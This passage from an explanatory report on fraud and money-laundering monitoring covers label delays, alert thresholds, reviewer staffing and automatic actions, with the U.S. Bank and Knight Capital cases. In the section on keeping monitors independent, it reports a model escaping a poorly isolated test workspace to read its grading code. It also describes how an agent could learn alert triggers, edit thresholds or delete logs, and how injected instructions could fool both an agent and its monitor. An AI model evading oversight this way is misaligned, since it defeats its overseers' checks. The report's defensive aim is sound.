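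Real failures tend to cluster because one broken connection affects many customers. If the variance of the counts were twice what was assumed, either rule would raise several false alarms a day. The normal level also changes with the time of day. A bank therefore has to estimate the normal pattern from its own records, and *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) treats this as a separate phase before live monitoring begins.

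### Late labels and changing fraud

The quality of a supervised score depends on the outcomes it learns from, and these arrive late. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delay in a working system. Only 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, while most took up to a week or ten days. The invented bank's monitor misses 50 frauds a day. If victims notice them at the same pace, about 35 of the 50 will still be recorded as legitimate a day later, and a model trained on those records would learn to treat such payments as safe.

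Waiting solves this, but by then the examples are old. Payment companies commonly use observation windows of 120 days or more when they evaluate fraud models, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026). As a compromise, the card-fraud system in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* averages the scores of two models, one trained on investigators' answers and the other on older payments whose outcomes have had time to arrive.

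Fraud also changes over time. In Tan and colleagues' data, confirmed frauds ranged from 38 to 90 a week for seven weeks and then jumped to 235. Their test released outcomes only after a two-week delay, so retraining could not have adapted the tree models to that jump in time. Leitão and colleagues point out that some of the change is a response to the monitor itself. If a bank becomes good at stopping one scheme, the scheme may also disappear from its recent records, and a model trained only on those records could miss it when it returns.

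### Outcomes that nobody ever sees

Some labels never arrive, and which ones are missing depends on the monitor's own decisions. This problem, called selective labels, affects both refused payments and unflagged payments that no victim reports. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes it from delay alone. Measured performance is only out of date if the delay is unrelated to the model or the outcome, but it is biased if the model's decisions determine which outcomes appear.

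*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) simulated what happens when a bank treats everything it blocked as fraud. Honest customers who were blocked enter the record as fraudsters, so the model's mistakes count as successes when the bank next tests it. The simulated bank believed its false positive rate was 5%, but the true rate was much higher.

One of Tomitsuka and colleagues' tasks shows the opposite error, in which thieves are recorded as honest. The simulated platform's old risk engine had warned 659 couriers in the first half of the year and removed 203 of them, almost all thieves. But 254 of the 456 it did not remove were also thieves. An AI agent used this history as labels to train a model. The model looked excellent because it ranked a recorded thief above a recorded honest courier about 93% of the time, but the agent's final decisions caught none of the 78 thieves it was meant to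 find. With a different prompt, the same AI compared delivery records with the destination buildings and caught 40 of the 78 without banning an honest courier. The first prompt had pointed the agent towards the old history, so the comparison is weak evidence of which labels an agent would choose unprompted, but it does show that a high test score can be useless if the test uses the same faulty record as the training.

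Reviewers also make errors. Suppose that the invented bank's reviewers wrongly clear 10% of the 150 real frauds among the day's alerts and wrongly refuse 2% of the 1,350 legitimate payments. The day's record then shows 162 frauds, of which 27, or one in six, were legitimate payments. Victims will eventually report many of the 15 cleared frauds, but customers whose payments were refused may simply pay another way, leaving their records wrong. Once the bank retrains the detector on these records, it gives similar legitimate payments higher scores. More of them then reach reviewers, and the high score seems to confirm some reviewers' suspicions. In laundering cases, the records of wrongly cleared accounts stay wrong too, because there is often no victim to complain.

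*On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) criticises the common assumption that investigators label every alert correctly. A bank can limit the harm from wrong labels by recording how it obtained each one. A victim's report or a completed investigation should count for more in training than a six-minute judgment, and a payment that expired without review should have no label.

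### Reviewing a random sample

Manual review of randomly chosen payments reveals some of the fraud that a monitor misses, but a simple random sample finds few cases for the effort. The invented bank has 998,500 unflagged payments a day, 50 of them fraudulent. Reviewing 1,000 of these at random each day would take nearly 17 shifts a day and find one fraud every 20 days on average.

The bank can sample more heavily where missed fraud is more likely, as long as it records each payment's chance of selection. Suppose that 20 of the 50 missed frauds are among the 10,000 payments with scores just below the threshold. Reviewing 300 of these at random each day takes five shifts and finds about 18 frauds a month. Each reviewed payment represents about 33 in the group, so the bank would estimate that it misses 600 frauds a month there. For the other 988,500 payments, the bank still depends mainly on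 complaints. Random review works better for accounts, because illicit accounts are more common than fraudulent payments. At the 1% rate assumed in Project Hertha, a sample of 300 would include about three illicit accounts.

Auditing more payments can increase the total number that people must review. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) simulated random audits on public data to decide which payments a bank could safely approve automatically. For online purchases, auditing 5% of cases left people reviewing 27.0% of all purchases in total. At 10%, the total fell to 23.2% because better evidence allowed more automatic approval, but at 30% it rose to 37.6% because of the audits themselves. These audit rates suit data in which nearly 4% of purchases are fraudulent. At the invented bank, a 10% audit would mean about 100,000 reviews a day.

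Late labels weaken audits too. On card payments with a 10% audit rate, Deng found enough evidence to authorise automation 25.4% of the time when labels were immediate, but only 2.9% when they took seven hours. Deng also proves that past audits cannot guarantee today's error rate without an assumption about how fast fraud changes, because the audit record would look the same if a new scheme had started this morning.

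Sampling unflagged cases also can't provide labels for refused ones. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes a control group, a percentage of payments that the merchant always approves. This gives unbiased labels but lets some fraud through. If the invented bank let 1% of its alerts through, it would lose about €1,500 a day, or €550,000 a year, and some customers would lose money to frauds the bank had already flagged. Phoning a random sample of customers whose payments it refused would be cheaper and easier to defend, though scam victims sometimes insist the payment is genuine.

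### Keeping the monitor independent

If a monitor shares a part with the system it watches, one fault can disable both. Suppose the invented bank counts payment failures from the payment service's own log, and the service crashes so badly that it stops writing the log. The count and the cumulative sum both drop to zero, and the screen looks better than on a normal day. A test payment sent every minute from a separate machine would reveal the crash, and so would an alarm for missing data.

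Shared code causes a similar problem. If the payment system and the monitor use the same currency converter, and it reads yen as euros, both will produce the same wrong amount. The old decisions a monitor learns from are also a shared input. The agent trained on the courier platform's history reproduced the old engine's blind spot, but the engine's mistakes had not affected the delivery records.

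The same reasoning applies when the monitored system is an AI agent. Suppose an agent that handles refunds approves 50 of 1,000 fraudulent claims, and a monitor misses 10% of bad approvals. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 5 claims get past both. If both run on the same language model and the same false claims fool them, up to 50 could. Instructions hidden in a customer's message to manipulate the agent might also manipulate a monitor that reads the message. The monitor should therefore use a different model or, better, a different kind of detector, and it should check the bank's ledger instead of relying on the agent's account of its actions.

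There is little direct evidence on shared models in fraud monitoring, but two of the experiments above support the same conclusion. In Project Hertha, the payment system's monitor found 39% of illicit accounts, and the banks' own monitors found 44%. Using both found 49%, because the payment system's data showed links that no single bank could see. Tan and colleagues compared two ways for a language model to learn from its past errors. When the model wrote itself free-text lessons, it went on to block 15% to 41% of payments, depending on the model. When a separate program checked each proposed rule against confirmed outcomes before admitting it, the model blocked about 5% to 6% of payments.

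An agent should also have no access to its monitor. While Tomitsuka and colleagues were developing their test, one model escaped from a poorly isolated workspace and read the code that graded it. An agent that did this at a bank could learn which actions trigger an alert, and one with permission to edit files could change the threshold or delete the log. Complete separation is expensive, and a small organisation will probably have to share some data feeds. It can find out which feeds the monitor depends on by cutting off or corrupting each one in a test environment and checking whether the monitor still raises an alarm.

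## Setting the alert threshold and the size of the review team

Once a bank has a detector, it still has to choose the alert threshold. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also flags more genuine payments, each of which takes up a reviewer's time. The threshold and the size of the review team are therefore a single decision, even if different departments set them.

Suppose the invented bank is choosing between two thresholds on the same score. Its earlier setting of 1,500 alerts a day lies between them.

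| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recall | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Frauds flagged per day | 160 | 120 |
| Legitimate payments flagged per day | about 2,000 | about 500 |
| Alerts per day | about 2,160 | about 620 |
| Precision | 7.4% | 19% |
| Reviewers needed, at 60 alerts a shift | 36 | 11 |

### Why most alerts are false

Both thresholds separate fraud from genuine payments well. Under A, a fraudulent payment is 400 times as likely to become an alert as a legitimate one (80% against 0.2%), and under B it is 1,200 times as likely. But the bank handles 4,999 legitimate payments for every fraud, and the two ratios combine in a simple way:

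> odds of fraud among alerts = odds of fraud among all payments × recall ÷ false positive rate

This gives 400 ÷ 4,999 for A, or about 8 frauds for every 100 false alerts, and about 24 for B. If the bank wanted half its alerts to be real while still catching 80% of fraud, it would need a false positive rate of 0.016%, less than a tenth of A's.

Where fraud is rarer, a smaller share of the same detector's alerts are real. Zeimarani and colleagues calculate that Pix customers contested 0.030% of transactions in 2025 and that banks accepted 0.0056% as fraud. The invented bank's 0.02% lies between those figures. At 0.0056%, only 2.2% of the alerts under threshold A would be real. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) puts fraud in the European Economic Area at about 0.002% of the value of payments in 2024, or €4.2 billion. The formula can't use a share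 of value directly, because a few very large company transfers can greatly increase the total value without adding many payments.

Suppliers often summarise a detector's quality by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate payment. When fraud is rare, the AUC can be a poor guide for buyers. In their simulation of Pix, Zeimarani and colleagues removed the detector's information about the receiving account's past payments. The AUC rose from 0.94 to 0.99, but the precision of the alerts fell from 6.3% to 2.8%, and the share of fraud by value that the system flagged or blocked fell from 88% to 43%. The AUC averages over millions of payments that never come near the threshold, whereas alerts come only from the top of the ranking. Buyers should therefore ask for precision and recall at the number of alerts their team can review.

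### When a review is worth its cost

A high share of false alerts doesn't prove that the threshold is too low, because a review is cheap compared with a fraud. The bank can work out how likely fraud must be before a review pays for itself. It needs six quantities:

- p is the probability that the payment is fraudulent.
- r is the chance that a reviewer refuses a fraudulent payment in time.
- L is the loss that a refusal avoids.
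- c is the cost of one review.
- w is the chance that a reviewer wrongly refuses a legitimate payment.
- h is the harm done by a wrongful refusal.

A review gains L only if the payment is fraudulent and the reviewer refuses it, so the expected gain is p·r·L. The bank pays c every time. It also causes the harm h if the payment is legitimate and the reviewer refuses it anyway, which has probability (1 − p)·w. The bank should send the payment to a reviewer when

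> p·r·L > c + (1 − p)·w·h

which is the same as

> p > (c + w·h) ÷ (r·L + w·h)

Suppose r is 0.7, L is €1,000, c is €5, w is 0.03 and h is €50. The limit is then 6.5 ÷ 701.5, or about 0.9%, so a review pays for itself even if 99 out of 100 such payments are genuine.

With enough reviewers, threshold A stops 112 frauds a day and saves €112,000. Reviews cost €10,800 and wrongful refusals €3,000, which leaves €98,200. Threshold B saves €84,000, or €80,150 after costs. A is better by about €18,000 a day, although more than 92% of its alerts are false.

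The 0.9% limit applies to the next payment the bank might add to the queue, and average precision is a poor guide to that payment. The table below divides the bank's payments into bands, starting with the highest scores. It includes the 10,000 payments just below the 1,500-alert setting, which contained 20 missed frauds in the earlier example.

| Payments, from the highest score down | Frauds | Share fraudulent | Shifts needed | Net gain per day |
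|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First 620 (threshold B) | 120 | 19.4% | 10 | €80,150 |
| Next 880 (up to 1,500 alerts) | 30 | 3.4% | 15 | €15,325 |
| Next 660 (up to threshold A) | 10 | 1.5% | 11 | €2,725 |
| Next 9,340 | 10 | 0.1% | 156 | −€53,695 |

The returns shrink quickly as the review team grows. Together, the last 11 reviewers needed for threshold A add less than €3,000 a day, and going much further down the ranking would cost far more than it saved.

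The limit also depends on the amount at stake. It is about 9% for a payment of €100 and about 0.09% for one of €10,000. A single threshold for all payments therefore sends too many small payments to reviewers and too few large ones. L should exclude money the bank could recover later, though at Brazil's 2025 recovery rate this lowers L only from €1,000 to about €910.

The value of r is harder to estimate. Reviewers may find a stolen password easier to recognise than a scam in which the real customer insists on paying, and they may become less careful as the number of alerts grows. If r is 0.5, the limit rises to 1.3%, still just low enough to include the last band of threshold A. The rule also requires p to be a probability, but many detectors produce scores that only rank payments. The bank can convert a score into a probability by calculating the share of past payments in each score range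 that were fraudulent.

### What false alerts cost customers

At threshold A, reviewers would wrongly refuse about 60 legitimate payments a day, compared with 15 at threshold B, but they would stop 28 more frauds. The better threshold depends on h, the average harm from a wrongful refusal. A customer may only be embarrassed when a restaurant bill is refused, but could lose a house if the deposit is refused. B would be better if h were more than about €450.

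The rule above also leaves out customers whose payments the bank delays and then approves. If each delay costs d, the condition becomes

> p·r·L > c + (1 − p)·(w·h + d)

Even a small d matters, because it applies to nearly every false alert. If d is €5 per delay, the limit rises from 0.9% to 1.6%, and the last band of threshold A is no longer worth reviewing. Above about €12, threshold B is better than A overall. A bank could estimate d by comparing customers whose payments were delayed with similar customers whose payments were not, to see how many in each group close their accounts or stop paying by transfer.

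A low number of wrongful refusals can mean that many alerts are going unreviewed. In the Pix simulation, a fully staffed system using a fixed threshold refused about 404 legitimate payments in 20 days, and analysts made 361 of those mistakes. With half the analysts, the total fell to 127 because most alerts never reached an analyst.

In anti-money-laundering work, a false alert can affect a customer for much longer. In *Testimony of John Court*, Court (2026) told a US House subcommittee that pressure from bank examiners leads banks to close accounts and label ordinary customers "high risk". He said the label brings so much compliance work that banks generally can't feasibly keep the customer. Court spoke for the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks and wants lighter reporting duties, and he did not say how many accounts banks had closed.

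The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 banks about their work in 2017, gives some idea of how many people could be affected. The banks had about 2.36 million high-risk customers. At the median bank, roughly 6% of high-risk customers were the subject of a suspicious activity report. The other 94% faced the consequences of the label without any reported suspicion, though they weren't necessarily mislabelled, because a customer can be high-risk without having done anything wrong.

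### Running threshold A with half the reviewers

If the bank chooses threshold A but has only 18 reviewers, they can handle only 1,080 of the 2,160 alerts. If they review alerts in order of arrival, they reach about half of the frauds, and the net gain falls from €98,200 to about €49,100, assuming that payments go through when their alerts expire. With the same 18 reviewers, threshold B would yield a net gain of €80,150 and leave seven of them free for other work. An understaffed bank can therefore reduce its net gain by lowering its threshold, because false alerts take up time that reviewers need for more suspicious payments.

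Ranking the alerts by score recovers most of the loss. Whenever a reviewer becomes free, the system gives them the highest-scoring alert still waiting. If high-scoring alerts arrive evenly enough for someone to reach each one before its hold ends, the team would review the 620 alerts above threshold B and 460 from the next band over the day. The net gain would be about €88,200, which is €10,000 less than with a full team.

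Ranking payments by expected gain, p·r·L − c − (1 − p)·w·h, would work better than ranking them by score alone. A €5,000 payment with a 2% chance of fraud has an expected gain of about €64, while a €200 payment with a 20% chance has an expected gain of about €22. Ranking by score would put the €200 payment first.

The same calculation shows whether to hire another reviewer. A nineteenth reviewer would work through 60 more alerts from the second band and add about €1,000 a day after the cost of the reviews, while a twenty-sixth would add only about €250.

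### Matching reviewers' hours to demand

The hours people work can matter as much as the size of the team, so hiring isn't always the cheapest remedy. Threshold A needs 36 six-hour shifts, or 216 hours of review a day. If those shifts are spread evenly, nine reviewers are on duty at any time and can handle 90 alerts an hour. But if 150 alerts an hour arrive around midday and only 30 an hour at night, some alerts will expire at midday and some reviewers will be idle at night.

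Zeimarani and colleagues measured this effect in their Pix simulation, published in September 2026. The simulation has 1.08 million accounts that make about 36 million payments in 30 days, with fraud at 0.0056%, the rate that banks accepted in 2025. A detector scores each payment, and a rule then lets it through, blocks it or holds it for an analyst. The analysts take alerts in order of arrival, and a held payment goes through if nobody decides within the Pix hold limit. The standard team has six analysts, who are busy about 80% of the time.

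With the analysts' hours spread evenly over the day, 52% of the alerts from a fixed threshold expired. When the same hours followed payment volume, 2% expired, and the share of fraud value lost fell from 27% to 12% without a better detector.

The figure of 36 reviewers for threshold A includes no slack. If every reviewer is busy every minute, any chance cluster of alerts creates a queue that nobody has time to clear. If reviewers are busy 80% of the time, A needs 45 of them and B needs 13.

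Zeimarani and colleagues then made the team smaller and compared the fixed threshold with a queue-aware rule, which raises the threshold as the queue grows. The table gives averages over ten simulated runs.

| Analysts | Alerts expired, fixed | Alerts expired, queue-aware | Fraud value lost, fixed | Fraud value lost, queue-aware |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 2% | 1% | 13% | 22% |
| 5 | 19% | 1% | 18% | 22% |
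| 4 | 59% | 3% | 29% | 24% |
| 3 | 77% | 12% | 34% | 32% |

Under the fixed rule, losing one of six analysts raised the expiry rate from 2% to 19%, so a team that copes well on a normal day may fail when one person is ill. With a full team, the fixed rule did better than the queue-aware rule, partly because it also blocked the highest-scoring payments without review, which the queue-aware rule did not. It no longer had that advantage with three analysts.

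In the table, the queue-aware rule looks better with four analysts, but ten further runs did not confirm this. In those runs, the gap between the rules was 1.7 percentage points, which was within the margin of error. The table's loss figures are also lowered by money the system saved later by stopping mules from passing it on, which works only if every bank uses the same rule. For a single bank, the share of fraud value stopped at the victim's own payment is more informative. With half the team, that share was 40% under the queue-aware rule and 24% under the fixed rule.

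The 77% is higher than a staff shortage alone would produce. The alerts amounted to work for about five analysts, so three should have been able to review roughly 60% of them. A likely explanation is that the analysts reviewed alerts in order of arrival. In an overloaded queue, the oldest alert is always about to expire, so an analyst who picks it up may finish too late. If so, the estimate of €49,100 for the invented bank's 18 reviewers is too optimistic, and working in order of arrival is an even worse choice than it seemed.

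The queue-aware rule can fail too. When Zeimarani and colleagues made the detector much noisier, so many payments scored near the maximum that raising the threshold no longer reduced the number of alerts, and 99% of alerts expired. With five times as much fraud and the same six analysts, no rule stopped more than 16% of the fraud value at the victim's payment. A bank that adjusts its threshold automatically should check that the adjustment still works when the detector performs badly or fraud surges.

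All these results depend on assumptions about the analysts for which Zeimarani and colleagues found no public source. They assumed that the median review takes six minutes and that analysts refuse 3% of legitimate payments, 85% of payments from hijacked accounts, and only 55% of payments that a criminal has talked the customer into making. If reviews took twice as long, a full team would perform like one half its size. The direction of the staffing result probably holds for any bank with short holds and busy hours, but a bank should measure its own review times and error rates before it relies on the percentages in these results.

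### Are more than 90% of money-laundering alerts false?

People who sell or write about monitoring software often say that over 90% of money-laundering alerts are false. *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post by Furst on the site of the software company DataVisor, puts the figure at 90% to 95% and attributes it to a report by the accounting firm PwC. PwC's data do not appear to be public, so readers cannot check which banks the figure covers or what counted as false.

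The best primary evidence on how often alerts lead to suspicious activity reports comes from a Bank Policy Institute survey of 19 banks. In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 reports, or about four per 100 alerts. The rate varies widely between banks. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2020), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, describes a community bank that reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, opened 60 investigations and filed nine reports, or about one per 800 alerts.

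These figures support the claim that most alerts at US banks lead to no report, but they do not show that 96% of alerts were false. One report can cover several alerts, and some reports start with an employee's suspicion rather than an alert. An analyst may also clear a real launderer, and a report records only a suspicion.

The survey found that law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports. That rate is a poor measure of how useful the reports are, because investigators can search them without contacting the bank. According to GAO, agencies with direct access searched the database for about 133,000 cases in 2018, up 31% from 2014. An estimated 74% or more of the federal staff who used bank reports in their work had no other source for the information or only a less efficient one.

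The share of false alerts also depends on where a bank sets its threshold. OCBC's team, for example, confirmed a high share of its alerts but could investigate only a tiny fraction of the cases its system scored. Almost any bank could make most of its alerts real by looking only at the most obvious cases. To judge whether its threshold is right, a bank has to look at the cases just below the threshold.

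### Alert caps at U.S. Bank

For several years, U.S. Bank, one of the largest banks in the United States, checked activity that fell below its alert thresholds. The *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that enforces anti-money-laundering rules, describes what the bank found and how it responded.

From at least 2009 until 2014, the bank set its monitoring software to produce a fixed number of alerts a month. It ran 22 kinds of query on its transactions and capped the six that produced the most alerts. After an account triggered one alert, another rule suppressed new query alerts on it for 90 days, however suspicious its activity became. In 2012 the bank had over $340 billion in assets and only 30 investigators. An employee wrote in notes that the number of alerts reviewed was "based solely on staffing levels".

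From 2007 the bank also ran below-threshold tests, in which investigators reviewed a sample of transactions just below the alert threshold. In November 2011 its staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed in these tests over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the tests in April 2012 and kept the caps.

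A yield of 50% just below the threshold is about 12 times that of the banks in the 2017 survey, which filed about four reports per 100 alerts. U.S. Bank was leaving cases unread that were much more suspicious than the alerts other banks were reviewing. In about 2014 a consultant examined 68 accounts that had fallen below the limits and could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them, or 38%. Even allowing for the small sample, the true share was probably above a quarter.

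The bank later re-examined several six-month periods and generated more than 24,000 alerts that it had not previously reviewed. It filed 2,121 late reports, 1,528 of them related to suppressed alerts, on over $700 million of suspicious activity. The total is about nine reports per 100 alerts, far below the 50% in the tests. The tests covered only cases just under the limits, and the yield is normally lower for lower-ranked cases. The 50% was therefore strong evidence for lowering the thresholds, but the bank could not use it to decide how far to lower them.

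Managers knew about the staffing problem. In December 2009 the officer in charge of the anti-money-laundering programme wrote that the team was "stretched dangerously thin" and that an increase in the number of alerts worked was "imminent and necessary". FinCEN found that the bank kept the caps so that it could employ fewer people. It set a penalty of $185 million, and the bank's parent company agreed to forfeit $528 million in a related criminal case. The banks in the 2017 survey spent an average of about $170,000 per compliance employee. At that rate, doubling the team of 30 would have cost U.S. Bank about $5 million a year.

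A test of payments below the alert threshold has to use a narrow band of scores. In the invented bank's 1,500-alert setting, 0.2% of the 10,000 payments below the threshold are fraudulent. This is under the break-even limit of 0.9%, so testing across all of them would lead the bank to leave the threshold alone. But 10 of the 20 frauds are in the top 660 payments, where the share is 1.5% and review is worthwhile. If reviewers checked 300 payments a day from that band for ten days, the sample would contain about 45 frauds, compared with 28 if the share were at the break-even limit. The bank would have to count frauds that victims reported later as well as those the reviewers recognised.

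### Fitting alerts to staff, or staff to the risk

FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, says the volume of alerts "should not be tailored solely to meet existing staffing levels". Before the U.S. Bank case, FinCEN had told the industry that capping alerts based on staff numbers was reckless.

Banks reply that nobody can investigate everything. Court argues that examiners expect perfect paperwork in every area, and that banks file many reports that help nobody because they fear penalties for omissions. In 2026 the US Treasury proposed revising its rule on anti-money-laundering programmes to let banks give less attention to lower-risk areas. Court supports the proposal and wants examiners to accept that a bank will miss some suspicious activity.

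Neither position requires a bank to review every unusual transaction, so the two are closer than they look. U.S. Bank could not defend keeping its limit after half of the sampled transactions had led to reports, though it could have defended a limit if its tests had found almost nothing below it. The proposed rule would probably not have changed that, because a bank can hardly call an area low-risk when its own tests show otherwise.

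Money laundering differs from payment fraud in who bears the loss. When the invented bank misses a fraud, the bank or its customer loses €1,000, so the break-even rule gives the bank a reason to hire reviewers. When a bank misses a launderer, the harm falls mostly on other people, and the bank may even earn fees from the account. If it counted only its own losses, L would be close to zero and almost no review would pay for itself. The regulator's penalty gives the bank a loss of its own to count, but only if the regulator is likely to find out. U.S. Bank's compliance staff generally did not volunteer problems to the regulator, and the chief compliance officer removed references to the caps from a presentation for the chief executive.

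The number of reviewers is fixed on any given day, so an overloaded team has to leave some alerts unread. The bank can choose which alerts to review by expected gain instead of order of arrival, and record how many expired unread and what they were worth. Those figures and the results of below-threshold tests should go to someone who can increase the budget and who does not report to the manager whose costs would rise.

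## Deciding what the machine may do before a person answers

While a fraud alert waits for review, the software allows, holds or refuses the payment, and that action stands if no reviewer responds in time. A bank therefore has to decide in advance what the monitor may do by itself and how long each action lasts.

### From a log entry to a shutdown

| Action | What it does | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
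| Log | Records the event | Almost none |
| Warn | Shows the user a message they can dismiss | A few seconds, and less attention to the next warning |
| Delay | Slows the action, which then goes ahead | The money arrives late |
| Hold | Stops the action until someone decides or a time limit passes | The money arrives late or misses a deadline |
| Refuse | Ends this payment or order | The customer has to pay another way |
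| Suspend an account | Stops everything the customer does | The customer may have no money for rent or food |
| Shut down a system | Stops the service for everyone | All customers lose the service |

The actions run from mild to severe, but scope and duration can change the order. Shutting down one faulty server for ten minutes may do less harm than suspending a customer's only account over a weekend. A suspension can also cost people their income, which is why Uber's automatic suspensions of drivers ended up in court.

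One of the harsher actions appears in Brazil's rules for Pix, its instant payment system. Since September 2025, a bank that has marked a customer for involvement in fraud must reject every Pix payment to or from that customer, except returns. A mark lasts five years. Zeimarani and colleagues note that new rules in September 2026 let customers contest a mark and required a decision within seven days. A wrong mark could stop someone's Pix payments for a week even if the appeal succeeds.

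### Choosing which actions may be automatic

The choice depends mainly on how fast the loss grows while the alert waits for a person. If p is the probability that the alert is right, acting at once makes sense when

> p × loss while waiting > (1 − p) × harm of acting while waiting

Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute. Suppose that staff needed ten minutes to respond, and that needlessly stopping the order router for that long would have cost $1 million in lost business. An automatic stop would then have been worthwhile if the probability of a real fault was above about 1%. The fictitious employee on the payroll costs about €11 an hour, so stopping the salary before a manager has read the alert would save almost nothing.

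This comparison assumes that a person can undo the action. A reviewer can release a held payment, although the customer may have missed a deadline by then. Once an instant payment has settled, a bank recovers little of it. A short hold is therefore a good temporary action even when fraud is fairly unlikely. Some actions that look mild are hard to undo, such as telling an employer that the monitor has flagged a named employee for possible theft.

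The bank also has to count harm to other people. A wrongly held payment takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time but may harm the customer far more than the bank, so a bank that counted only harm to itself would hold too many payments. It would also let faulty trading programs run too often, because some of the damage falls on other investors.

Finally, the person may never answer, so every automatic action needs a rule for that case. The table applies these points to four examples.

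| Case | What the software does at once | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious employee on the payroll | Logs it and alerts a manager | Alerts a more senior manager; the salary continues |
| Instant payment to a new payee | Holds it | Refuses it if fraud is likely, otherwise releases it |
| Burst of payments from an account that a thief may control | Holds outgoing payments and lets incoming ones through | Keeps the hold up to the legal limit while staff try to reach the customer |
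| Router sending more shares than customers ordered | Stops the router | Leaves it stopped |

In the last case, the software may stop the router, but only a person may restart it. If the router restarted by itself after ten minutes with the fault still there, the losses would resume.

### What happens when the time runs out

Under the Pix rules, a payment held by the paying bank settles after 30 minutes by day or 60 minutes at night if no one acts. A separate rule limits losses by capping transfers from personal accounts at R$1,000 between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m., unless the customer has raised the limit. The receiving bank may block a suspicious credit for up to 72 hours.

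A UK bank may delay a transfer until the end of the fourth business day after it received the order, according to *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat customers and markets. A payment ordered on a Thursday can therefore wait until the following Wednesday. But by the end of the first business day after it received the order, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. An unusual payment does not meet that standard by itself, and an alert with a 1.5% chance of fraud, like the lowest-scoring ones under threshold A, probably doesn't either.

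The bank may use the extra days only to contact the payer, the police or the other payment firms involved, and it must make the payment as soon as it establishes that it should. It normally has to tell the payer about the delay and the reason for it by the end of the next business day. It also owes the customer any interest and charges that the delay causes, even if it eventually refuses the payment, but not wider losses such as a missed investment.

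Some firms asked the FCA what to do if they were still suspicious on the fourth day but had learned nothing new. The FCA answered that a delay does not change the terms on which a bank may refuse a payment. The rule therefore sets a deadline but does not specify what happens to an unresolved case when the deadline passes, so each bank has to decide what its software does then.

EU banks have until the end of the next business day to complete ordinary transfers in euros. For instant transfers, the Instant Payments Regulation of 2024 gives them ten seconds, which is too short for a person to review the payment, so software has to pay or refuse. A new Payment Services Regulation will change the duties around that decision. PwC Legal's *The PSR and PSD3 move forward* (2026) describes compulsory monitoring by both the paying and the receiving firm, with strict liability for failures. TechRadar's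 *EU clamps down on online fraud and hidden fees* reports that receiving firms will have to freeze suspicious payments. According to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026), a parliamentary committee approved the agreed text on 5 May 2026. The regulation applies 21 months after it enters into force, so banks will not have to follow it before 2028.

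Where the law leaves the choice open, the invented bank can calculate whether to refuse or release a payment when its alert expires. Suppose the bank runs threshold A with 18 reviewers who take alerts in order of arrival, so that half of the 2,160 alerts expire. A wrongful refusal does €50 of harm, as before. The table compares the two defaults.

| Expired alerts, by score | Payments | Frauds | Gain per day from refusing |
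|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest (above threshold B) | 310 | 60 | €47,500 |
| Middle | 440 | 15 | −€6,250 |
| Lowest | 330 | 5 | −€11,250 |

Refusing every payment that expires would gain €30,000 a day over releasing them all, but refusing only the highest-scoring group would gain €47,500. Refusing a payment is better than releasing it when the probability of fraud is above about 4.8%. These figures are sensitive to the harm of a wrongful refusal. If that harm averaged more than €240, releasing the payments would be better even in the highest-scoring group.

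### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital's disaster began with a routine called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. According to the SEC, Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when a counter showed that the order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was full. In 2012 programmers reused Power Peg's on-switch for a new service, intending to delete the old code. A technician failed to update one of the eight servers, and no procedure required a colleague to check the work.

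Before the market opened, early orders hit the same fault and triggered 97 e-mails that named the router and contained the words "Power Peg disabled". Staff had almost an hour and a half to find the cause. But an automated message to a group only records the event unless someone in the group is required to respond.

When trading began, the router kept sending orders for customers whose purchases were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded this, but the router never received that information. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Exiting these positions cost over $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so some other investors paid the wrong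 price.

The unwanted trades collected in an account with a limit of $2 million. If they built up evenly, the account passed its limit in about a second. No software enforced the limit, and the monitoring screen lagged in heavy trading and showed inaccurate figures. Because the account mixed positions from several sources, the people watching could not quickly tell where the unwanted ones came from.

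Knight already had an automatic stop, but it covered only some strategies of a single trading group, shutting them down when their losses passed a limit. Knight also had a price check, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the opening, such as the 212 that caused the trouble. The simplest safeguard would have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That check would rarely stop a router that was working properly, and it takes little human judgment to recognize a difference of millions of orders as a fault.

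Knight's technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. A rule to stop first and investigate afterwards would have limited the damage even without a diagnosis. Knight had missed a chance to adopt such a rule in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system without asking whether others could send wrong orders. It later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) announced as its first case under the market access rule.

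### Citigroup, 2022

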